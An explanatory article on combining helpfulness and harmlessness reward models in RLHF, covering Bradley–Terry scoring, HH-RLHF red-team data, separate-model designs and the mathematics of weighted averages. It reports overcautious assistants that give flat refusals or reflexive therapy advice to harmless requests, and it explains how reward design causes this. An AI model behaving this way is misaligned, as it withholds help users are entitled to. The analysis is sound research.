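# Combining helpfulness and harmlessness reward models in RLHF: averaging and the choice of weights

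## What are reward models, and how do they train an assistant?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Developers use it when they can recognise a good answer but cannot write a rule for one, as is normally the case with chat assistants. They usually want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims sometimes conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to a request for a stranger's email address is the address, but sharing it could harm the stranger. Many developers therefore train a separate reward model to score answers for each aim, then add or average the two scores into a single training signal. The behaviour this signal encourages depends on where the scores come from and what a one-point difference means on each model's scale.

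*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations until it can follow instructions. Then they collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. In this step the language model is called the policy, because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, so developers have to limit the optimisation.

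RLHF dominated interest in post-training (everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text) in early 2023. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, but they still use learned reward models for qualities that no program can check. For example, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained its reasoning on rule-based rewards alone and added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final reinforcement-learning stage, once its reasoning was established (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

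### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pre-trained language model and adding an output layer that produces a single number. No annotator ever supplies such a number. Annotators only pick the better of two responses, and the link between their picks and the score is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) )

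Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts r until the annotators' recorded choices come out as probable as possible. That means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and E stands for the average over the dataset.

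If a reward model gives one response 1.5 and another −0.5, the gap is 2. Since σ(2) = 1/(1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response is about 88%. If the annotator picked that response, the pair adds only 0.13 to the loss. If the annotator picked the other, it adds 2.13, and training reduces the gap. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, and a gap of 4 to 98%.

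Only the difference between the two scores matters, because adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every difference unchanged. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would fit the same comparison equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study, and add a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Without such a convention, a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and neither does a comparison of scores across prompts.

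Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared predicted with actual preference rates in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The two matched very well for a model trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident. The match also weakens at high scores, which is where reinforcement learning pushes the assistant's responses.

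### What the annotators judged

That Anthropic paper is also the source of HH-RLHF, the dataset used in much of the research on combining helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues did not define either term in detail. They wanted to test a training method and mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit.

For the helpfulness data, workers asked a model for help with any text-based task in open-ended conversations, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The longer instructions asked for the kind of help that a friend or a subject expert would give, warned against rewarding invented facts or websites, and said the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. The "helpful" labels therefore partly reflect harmlessness, as well as whatever honesty the workers could detect without much fact-checking.

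For the harmlessness data, workers acted as red-teamers, people who deliberately attack a system to expose its faults. They tried to make the model help with something like a bank robbery or produce toxic language. At each turn they chose the *more harmful* response, and the reward model is trained to score the other one higher. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could follow an attack through to its end. An early version asked for the least harmful response, which confused some workers because they were also trying to provoke harmful ones.

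Because each conversation continued from the reply the worker chose, helpfulness dialogues tended to improve as they went on and red-team dialogues tended to get worse. After the first turn, the harmlessness data contain few examples of a really good reply to a harmful request. A high harmlessness score therefore means that red-teamers would seldom pick the reply as the worse of two, and a flat refusal easily meets that standard.

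The two goals have unequal amounts of data and the labels are noisy, both of which matter when averaging the scores. Bai and colleagues list three batches that add up to about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team ones. The last batch, which they gathered with their RLHF-trained models, contains no red-teaming. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The Bradley–Terry fit turns these comparisons into one smooth score per goal, but the score still summarizes what a small group of people preferred in 2022.

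The HH-RLHF dataset is still heavily used. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, count over 28,000 downloads a month and more than 501 publicly available reward models trained on it. Some recent work uses only the prompts. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes its RLHF prompts from HH-RLHF, leaves the old preference labels out of training, and scores the new responses with an openly available reward model.

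### Training the policy on the score

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where π is the policy, π₀ is its starting point, and y is a response sampled from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over responses from π. It is zero when the policy has not moved and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have given. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving.

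This objective has an exact solution, which Wang and colleagues give in the course of another derivation:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores 2 points above another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 when λ = 1 and e⁴ ≈ 55 when λ = 0.5. Z(x) absorbs the arbitrary per-prompt constant in the scores, so the constant has no effect here.

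Real training only approaches this solution, and the penalty can be very light. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001. Their KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected that it might be completely unnecessary. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine how heavily to penalise a bad answer, and they wrote that there is "no good reason" to use its raw score as the reward. Earlier work had done so, but they thought a rule that punished bad behaviour more strongly might be better.

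Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in Anthropic's 2022 work, is one of several ways to train an assistant with the score. PPO samples a response, scores it, and compares the score with the one predicted by another network, the value model. Responses that score above the prediction become more probable, and the rest become less probable. PPO also clips each update, so a word stops contributing once its probability has moved past a set ratio of its old value in the favoured direction. The method needs a lot of memory because it must hold the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the value model at the same time.

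Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and rates each one against the group:

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training raises the probability of the last response and lowers that of the first two. If all four had scored the same, the model would learn nothing from their scores. Advantages depend only on relative scores within the group, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt again has no effect. GRPO applies the KL penalty as a separate term, and some later recipes omit it. Wang and colleagues list OLMo 3 and Magistral as examples, but those recipes train on answers that a program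 can verify, where omitting the penalty is safer than when training on a learned score.

Best-of-k does not change the policy's weights. It samples k responses, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This takes k times as much generation, and the output distribution departs only modestly from the starting model's. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound on the KL divergence of log k − (k − 1)/k, or about 1.84 for k = 16. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 samples when they collected data this way.

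### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Researchers often call any group of reward models with an averaged output an ensemble, and the word covers two quite different situations.

In a same-target ensemble, every reward model estimates the same quantity. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, trained groups of five reward models on the same preference data, changing only the random seed. Each model estimates the quality that the annotators were judging, so when the models disagree, at least some of them are wrong. In one case, a single model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and the other models pulled the ensemble's score back down. If the models' errors were independent and of similar size, the average of five would have a fifth of the error variance of a single model. The errors are not fully independent, though, and averaging does not remove mistakes that all the models share. Eisenstein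 and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean, which can make sense because disagreement suggests that the score is unreliable.

A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model estimate different quantities. Tanwar and Atanasova show a pair of them ranking responses differently for a request that involved an email. The harmlessness model scored a refusal higher, which is consistent with reading the request as a privacy violation, while the helpfulness model scored the informative answer higher. Each may be correct about its own goal. With unlimited, perfect data, the members of an ensemble trained on the same target would converge on one score, but the helpfulness and harmlessness models would still rank these responses differently because the request sets privacy against usefulness. Averaging their scores sets an exchange rate between the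 two goals. The choice of rate is a decision about values, and statistical arguments about cancelling errors can't justify it.

In practice, the two cases mix. If the address appears on a public staff page, the harmlessness model's low score is an error, and a policy trained on that score will refuse a safe request. A developer cannot tell from the two scores alone which case they have.

### The averaged reward

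The simplest composite reward, meaning one training score built from several reward models, is

R(x, y) = ( r_help(x, y) + r_harm(x, y) ) / 2

where r_harm is high for harmless responses. The weighted form is

R_w(x, y) = w · r_help(x, y) + (1 − w) · r_harm(x, y), with w between 0 and 1,

and the plain average is the case w = 0.5. The number w is the nominal weight on helpfulness. Dividing by two changes less than it seems to. Training on the plain sum with coefficient λ is the same problem as training on the average with coefficient λ/2, and in GRPO the factor cancels out of the advantage altogether.

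Take the request for a stranger's email address, with invented scores for two responses:

| Response | r_help | r_harm | Average (w = 0.5) | w = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the address | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Declines | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the policy learns to give the address. At w = 0.4 it learns to decline, and the switch happens at about w = 0.45.

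Each column of raw scores still has its Bradley–Terry meaning. The helpfulness gap of 3 implies that 95% of helpfulness annotators would prefer the address, and the harmlessness gap of 2.5 implies that 92% of red-teamers would call it the more harmful reply. The gap of 0.25 in the average has no such interpretation. The sigmoid converts it to 56%, but no data support reading that as a share of annotators, because no one asked them which reply was better overall. For the same reason, even a good fit of the two reward models can't show whether 0.5 was the right weight.

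Researchers still use this construction as a baseline. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains Bradley–Terry reward models on HH-RLHF, combines them as a weighted sum, and varies the weight to trace the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. It holds the KL divergence from the starting model at 0.1 for every weight, instead of fixing the KL coefficient, so that no setting can look better merely by moving further from that model. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) instead combines a helpfulness score and a safety score so that a truly unsafe response earns zero however helpful it is. Under an average, a high enough helpfulness score can always make up for a low safety score.

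## Why train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models?

For Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both the helpfulness and red-team comparisons, so there were no separate scores to average. They found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and later teams that trained two models cite this tension.

### One reward model for both goals

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the policies recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised the policies for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness.

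Their evidence came from one 52-billion-parameter policy, scored on held-out prompts during training. On red-team prompts, its scores climbed into the upper tail of the same reward model's scores for the original red-team data. On helpfulness prompts, its scores stayed within the ordinary range. They expected such an assistant to be very difficult to red-team, but not very helpful.

They blamed the way they had collected the harmlessness data. It held few good replies to harmful requests, so a flat refusal was enough to score well. Learning to recognise and refuse harmful requests is also easier than learning to be useful. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, since refusals would still have scored well. They wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". They advised others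 to have workers choose the better reply instead of the more harmful one. Their explanation is plausible, but they had not yet collected the data that would test it.

Their immediate remedy was to use a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage, without changing the reward model. This partly solved the problem. A flat refusal presumably scores badly on an ordinary request, so a policy trained on more ordinary requests gains more from answering well. The mix of prompts therefore acts as a weight on the two goals, although it is not part of the reward.

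Bai and colleagues also found reasons to keep a single model. They trained reward models of different sizes on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness data to all red-team data in steps of 10%. Models trained on one goal alone did far worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both, and the larger the model, the less its accuracy depended on the exact proportions. They also tried multiplying the harmlessness part of the training loss by 10 instead of 1, which cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter model.

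They suggest that a reward model may in effect classify the request first and then apply the standard that fits it, and that larger models classify requests better. Also training large models to judge summaries did not reduce their accuracy on either the summaries or the original data. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness rather than from training one model on several skills.

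### Two models at Meta

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama 2* that a single reward model has to pick the better response to a prompt and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones, which may make it harder to train. They therefore trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when building Meta's open chat models. Annotators compared pairs of responses under separate guidelines for the two goals, and produced about 1.4 million comparisons in all.

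The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response that the annotators preferred, on comparisons held out from training.

| Held-out comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, preferred response "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, preferred response "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |

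Each model does best on its own goal, but the helpfulness model has the larger advantage. On safety, the safety model leads by only 1.7 points overall, partly because the overall figures include many close calls, on which both models do little better than chance. The gap is more meaningful on pairs where annotators saw a clear difference, with the safety model wrong on 5.7% and the helpfulness model on 10.1%. On helpfulness, the helpfulness model leads by 7 points overall and by 16 on the clear cases.

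The two models' training data also overlapped. Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness model on all of Meta's helpfulness data, plus samples from its safety data and from open-source datasets. They trained the safety model on safety and harmlessness data with 10% helpfulness data mixed in. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, which made up 47% of Meta's safety data. The choice between two safe responses probably depends largely on ordinary quality, which a model trained only to judge safety has little chance to learn.

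Meta therefore compared two mixtures of the same kinds of data. The model trained mostly on helpfulness data, with some safety data, judged safety almost as well as the safety model did, but the safety model was much worse at judging helpfulness. This supports limiting the share of safety data in the helpfulness model's training more than it supports training a separate model for safety. The comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all the data, so it can't show how much Meta gained by training two. Touvron and colleagues say only that the pattern is "potentially" due to the tension between the two goals.

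### Separate questions for the annotators

Developers can also separate the goals at the labelling stage. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University had annotators mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The annotators then ranked responses to the same prompt for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that answers in full ranks higher on helpfulness, and the one that refuses and mentions the legal risks ranks higher on harmlessness.

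Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels came from different conversations, but in this design both labels cover the same pair of responses, so conflicts between them are visible in individual pairs.

To measure the benefit of judging helpfulness and safety separately, Dai and colleagues also had annotators give a single overall preference for responses from the first round of the project. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on overall preference. Researchers inspected a tenth of the labels. Of those they inspected, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgments and fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

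A policy trained on the overall preferences became considerably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a policy trained with the Safe RLHF method. The two policies also used different training algorithms, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

The gain in agreement is believable, and it matters because a reward model can only be as consistent as its labels. But it is a reason to ask annotators separate questions, not to train separate models. Anthropic asked separate questions and then trained one model on the answers. The annotators also agreed more partly because they had less to decide. Someone who ranks the two serial-killer responses for helpfulness, and then for harmlessness, never has to decide which ranking should take priority.

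Separate models let developers use different kinds of label for each goal. Dai and colleagues trained their harmfulness model on safe/unsafe labels as well as rankings, so that a score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which rankings alone would not set.

### What happens inside a mixed reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova tested more directly whether training on both goals harms a reward model. They used six small open language models, three sizes of SmolLM2 (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters) and three sizes of GPT-2. They trained each one on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness part, and on both, using three random seeds for each, which produced 54 reward models. They evaluated these on public benchmarks that measure how often a reward model gives the best response the highest score, and sorted the benchmark tasks into 17 for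 helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness.

The models trained for only one goal turned out to be extreme. XSTest, one of the benchmark's sources, contains both safe prompts that sound dangerous and prompts that an assistant should refuse.

| Training data | Prompts to answer: proper answer scored higher | Prompts to refuse: refusal scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness only | 5.76% | 98.67% |
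| Helpfulness only | 91.36% | 11.51% |
| Both | 63.91% | 86.08% |

The harmlessness-only models scored a refusal above a proper answer almost regardless of the request. This fits Bai and colleagues' account of their data, in which a refusal is nearly always good enough. The helpfulness-only models did the reverse. If the two columns count equally, each kind of specialist gets about 52% right, barely better than chance, and the mixed models get 75%. Only the mixed models learned much about distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

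On many other tasks the mixed models did worse than the better specialist. To quantify the loss, Tanwar and Atanasova defined behavioural retention:

Retention = |C_both ∩ (C_help ∪ C_harm)| / |C_help ∪ C_harm|

Each C is the set of items that a model judged correctly. The measure is the share of items the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one single-goal model got right. This share averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It was high for simple behaviour, such as 0.958 on one set of standard instruction-following comparisons and 0.872 on refusals of offensive requests. It fell to about 0.24 on some sets of adversarial comparisons, in which the worse answer looks superficially helpful. Even when the mixed model ranked the responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero, so it separated good responses from bad ones less sharply.

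These averages overstate the damage because retention is measured against every item that either specialist got right, as if someone always knew which specialist to trust. If three models guess at random between two responses, at least one of the first two will be right on 75% of the items, and the third will retain only half of those.

The low scores on adversarial comparisons have a similar problem. Harmlessness-only models scored 64% to 74% there, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers. But the same models chose the better answer only 18% of the time on an easy set where it was plainly better. They may simply give low scores to full, polished answers, which is correct only when those answers are wrong.

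Model size also matters a great deal. The next table gives average accuracy for the SmolLM2 models.

| Model size | Harmlessness tasks: harmlessness-only | Harmlessness tasks: both | Helpfulness tasks: helpfulness-only | Helpfulness tasks: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 135 million | 69.3% | 50.7% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| 360 million | 71.1% | 62.8% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 72.5% | 72.1% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

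On harmlessness tasks, mixed training lowered the smallest model's score by almost 19 points and the largest model's by less than half a point. This agrees with what Bai and colleagues saw in much larger models. The GPT-2 models were an exception, losing between 9 and 13 points with no steady trend by size. At 1.7 billion parameters, the mixed and harmlessness-only models had nearly the same overall harmlessness score, but the mixed model did much better on safe prompts that it should answer and much worse on some sets of dangerous ones. On a collection of questions that assistants should decline, it scored 41% and the harmlessness-only model scored 92%.

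Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the source of the interference in individual neurons, the units inside a network whose activations depend on the input. They ranked neurons by average activation on each goal's data and set the activations of the top 10% to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by more than 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They conclude that neurons serving one goal often suppress the other.

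Much of this could be because the intervention damaged the models and made them guess more often. On two-way comparisons, nearly every accuracy moved towards 50%, whether it had started above or below. The harmlessness-only models' accuracy fell from 98.67% to about 71% on the XSTest prompts that should be refused and rose from 5.76% to about 33% on the prompts that should be answered. The scores also bunched around zero after the intervention, as expected if the models were guessing more often.

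The evidence about shared neurons is stronger. About 50% of the neurons important for either goal were important for both, compared with 30% for randomly drawn sets with the same spread across layers. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons, which make up under 5% of the total, lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons tied to just one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

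To test whether the shared neurons help both goals or put them in conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations from each single-goal model into the mixed one (activation patching). A task scored +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5 for shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones. If patching merely damaged the model, both copies should change accuracy in the same direction, so the negative average suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to be strong evidence either way.

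This evidence comes from small models and one dataset from 2022. Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any policies on their reward models or test the average of the two single-goal scores. Their results show that a small mixed model loses abilities that single-goal models have, but not that combining two single-goal models would work better than the mixed model.

### Where the conflict goes

The XSTest figures explain why that missing test matters. On a safe prompt that sounds dangerous, the harmlessness-only model usually scores the refusal higher and the helpfulness-only model usually scores the answer higher. With equal weights, the answer wins only if

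r_help(answer) − r_help(refusal) > r_harm(refusal) − r_harm(answer)

Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, not on the size of the gap, so we can't predict from the accuracies of 5.76% and 91.36% which side of this inequality is larger. Two specialist reward models can each do very well on their own tests and still produce a combined reward that favors refusing safe requests.

When a single model is trained on both goals, the data shares, loss weights and mix of prompts determine the trade-off between them, often without anyone deliberately choosing it. With two models, the formula that combines their scores sets the trade-off, so a developer can inspect it and change it without collecting new labels or retraining either reward model. But the developer then needs a rule for combining the scores, and the separate labels for each goal don't provide one. Touvron and colleagues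 used the safety score alone for flagged prompts and for responses that scored as unsafe, while Dai and colleagues let the weight on harm adjust during training. In the Peking University study, annotators weighed the two goals against each other only when they gave a single overall preference, and they agreed least on that question.

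## What does averaging the two scores do to the trained assistant?

The exact formula given earlier for the ideal result of training on a single score also applies to an averaged score. It shows how much each score counts when the two disagree.

### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt x, training tries to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ] − λ · E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

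Both averages are over responses sampled from the policy π. Since R = λ · log( e^(R/λ) ), the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −λ · E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/λ) ) ) ]

The bottom of this fraction is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution π*, and the objective becomes

J(π) = λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL( π ‖ π* )

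The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself, which is the formula given earlier:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( R(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

*DRPO* (2025), a method for making language models reason more briefly, applies this argument to a reward on length. The argument doesn't depend on where R comes from, so it also holds for a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

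### A geometric mixture of two policies

Putting R = w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harm into the formula splits the exponential into two factors. The starting policy splits as well, because π₀ = π₀^w · π₀^(1−w). Pairing the factors gives

π*(y|x) ∝ [ π₀ · e^(r_help/λ) ]^w · [ π₀ · e^(r_harm/λ) ]^(1−w) ∝ π_help(y|x)^w · π_harm(y|x)^(1−w)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and π_help and π_harm are the policies that training on each score alone would produce with the same λ. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive this result for a family of penalties that includes KL. With equal weights, the averaged policy is the geometric mean of the two single-goal policies, rescaled to sum to one.

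The request for a stranger's email address shows how averaging the scores differs from alternating between two assistants. Suppose a third possible response is to offer help contacting the person some other way, and the starting policy gives all three responses equally often. The scores are invented, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | r_help | r_harm | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Averaged reward | Coin toss between the two |
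| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the address | 2.0 | −1.5 | 88% | 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| Declines | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 69% | 13% | 34% |
| Offers another route | 1.0 | 0.6 | 12% | 31% | 65% | 21% |

The averaged policy mostly offers an alternative, although neither single-goal policy does so more than 31% of the time. Each single-goal policy has a most likely response that the other almost never gives, and multiplying their probabilities makes both of those responses less likely. The averaged policy still gives out the address 22% of the time, even though the harmlessness-only policy would do so only about once in 200 replies.

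The averaged policy's log-odds between any two responses are the weighted average of the two single-goal policies' log-odds. If one response scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and 2 points lower on harmlessness, equal weights cancel the differences, and the odds between the responses are the same as under the starting policy. So when the two scores conflict equally, the assistant's choice between the responses depends only on its earlier fine-tuning.

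The mixture can also only be as good as the policies that go into it. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a policy trained on a harmlessness score alone. That policy refused most prompts and got the highest harmlessness score in the comparison and the lowest helpfulness score. Putting weight on such a score mixes in a policy that refuses ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones.

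Shi and colleagues applied this mixture by training one policy per goal. For each next token (a word or part of a word), they raised each policy's probability to its chosen weight and multiplied the results. This is the same as taking a weighted sum of the logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. In theory, the result matches a policy trained on the weighted reward. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, the mixture generally did better than such a policy at summarisation and worse at balancing harmlessness against humour.

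The mismatch has two obvious causes. Training had not brought any of the policies exactly to its ideal, and mixing token by token only approximates mixing whole responses. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect training is at most proportional to the largest gap in log-probability between the real single-goal policies and the ideal ones, but this limit grows exponentially with the distance the policies have moved from the starting model.

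Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that developers should train separately for each reward from the start. They say that when a single score combines both goals, the goals compete within each update to the network and the policy ends up mediocre at both. Their method trains a separate branch of one model for each reward and combines the branches' logits. They report that it came first among the reinforcement-learning methods they compared on helpfulness and safety benchmarks. Mixing rewards and mixing policies have the same ideal result, so the gain must come either from easier training or from their method's extra penalty on responses that score badly on any one goal, which a plain average lacks.

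### How a high score pays for a low one

The weighted sum lets a gain on one goal compensate for a loss on the other at a fixed rate. If w is the weight on helpfulness, a gain of one unit of helpfulness offsets a loss of w/(1 − w) units of harmlessness, which is 1 unit at w = 0.5 and 1.5 units at w = 0.6. The units are log-odds of preference, which is what a Bradley–Terry score measures.

Averaging trades helpfulness against harmlessness at the same rate at every level of harm. Suppose a response already beats some reference response on helpfulness 99% of the time. Raising that to 99.6% adds one unit to its helpfulness score, though few users would notice. At equal weights, this gain offsets a fall from 50% to 27% in the chance of beating the reference on harmlessness. For a response already at 27%, the same gain would offset a fall to 12%.

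*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) compares averaging to linear utility in economics. A person with linear utility is risk-neutral and cares only about the average outcome. Likewise, if one policy always scores 0 on harmlessness and another scores +3 half the time and −3 the other half, an averaged reward rates them equally. It also keeps rewarding improvements to a score that is already satisfactory, even when improving a dangerously low score would do more good. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that the weighted sum treats values as "linear and mutually compensatory", so that a sufficiently high utility score can offset a severe violation.

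Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good on a goal if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Response 1 is good with probability 0.9 on each of two goals. Response 0 is good with probability 0.45 on one goal and 0.99 on the other.

| | First goal | Second goal | Sum of log-odds | Chance of being good on both |
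| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response 1 | 0.90 (log-odds 2.20) | 0.90 (log-odds 2.20) | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Response 0 | 0.45 (log-odds −0.20) | 0.99 (log-odds 4.60) | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The two responses have exactly the same summed score, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. Response 1 has odds of 9 to 1 on each goal, and 9 × 9 = 81. Response 0 has odds of 9 to 11 on one goal and 99 to 1 on the other, and 9/11 × 99 = 81. Both sums therefore equal log 81, or about 4.39. A policy trained on the sum would keep the starting policy's odds between the two responses, although response 1 is almost twice as likely to be good on both goals.

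If the first goal is harmlessness, people would judge response 0 worse than the reference more often than not. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 then wrongly breaks the tie in favor of response 0. It scores 2.68 against 2.20 for response 1, and with λ = 1 training multiplies its odds against response 1 by about 1.6.

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two probabilities, which assumes that judgments on the two goals are independent given the prompt and response. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but it is doubtful, since an annotator who dislikes a reply may mark it down on everything. Even without the assumption, response 1 is more likely to be good on both goals, with a probability between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with between 0.44 and 0.45 for response 0.

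The effect also appears in trained models. Wang and colleagues trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models, with 220 million parameters each, on HH-RLHF, and then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the weighted sum of their scores. They also trained a policy on transformed scores, which flatten out once a response is good enough. At a similar KL divergence, the policy trained on the raw sum more often produced responses with one high score and one low one. Best-of-k sampling with 191 samples showed the same pattern. Best-of-k involves no reinforcement learning, so the sum itself must cause at least part of the imbalance. In the untrained policy's responses, a higher score on one measure tended to come with a lower score on the other, so best-of-k had many lopsided responses to select from.

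### Which trade-offs a weight can reach

A well-known mathematical argument based on the Pareto frontier supports the weighted sum, even though compensation seems to make it a poor tool. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal policies. Any sensible training method should end on the frontier, since a policy off it could be improved on one goal without losing anything on the other.

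Each policy corresponds to a point on a chart with average helpfulness on one axis and average harmlessness on the other. A developer who has two policies can make a third by tossing a coin at the start of each conversation to decide which one answers. The third policy's averages lie halfway between those of the first two, and a biased coin can give any other point on the line segment joining them. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

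All policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. Maximising the sum pushes the line outwards until it just touches the set. Because the set is convex, meaning it has no dents, changing the slope lets the line touch every point of the frontier, so every frontier policy maximises the sum for some pair of positive weights. Qiu and colleagues prove this for policies that may choose at random, and credit earlier work for the convexity. Conversely, every policy that maximises the sum with positive weights is on the frontier. This converse can fail if one weight is zero, because the sum then ignores one goal and maximising it can give a policy that is needlessly bad at that goal.

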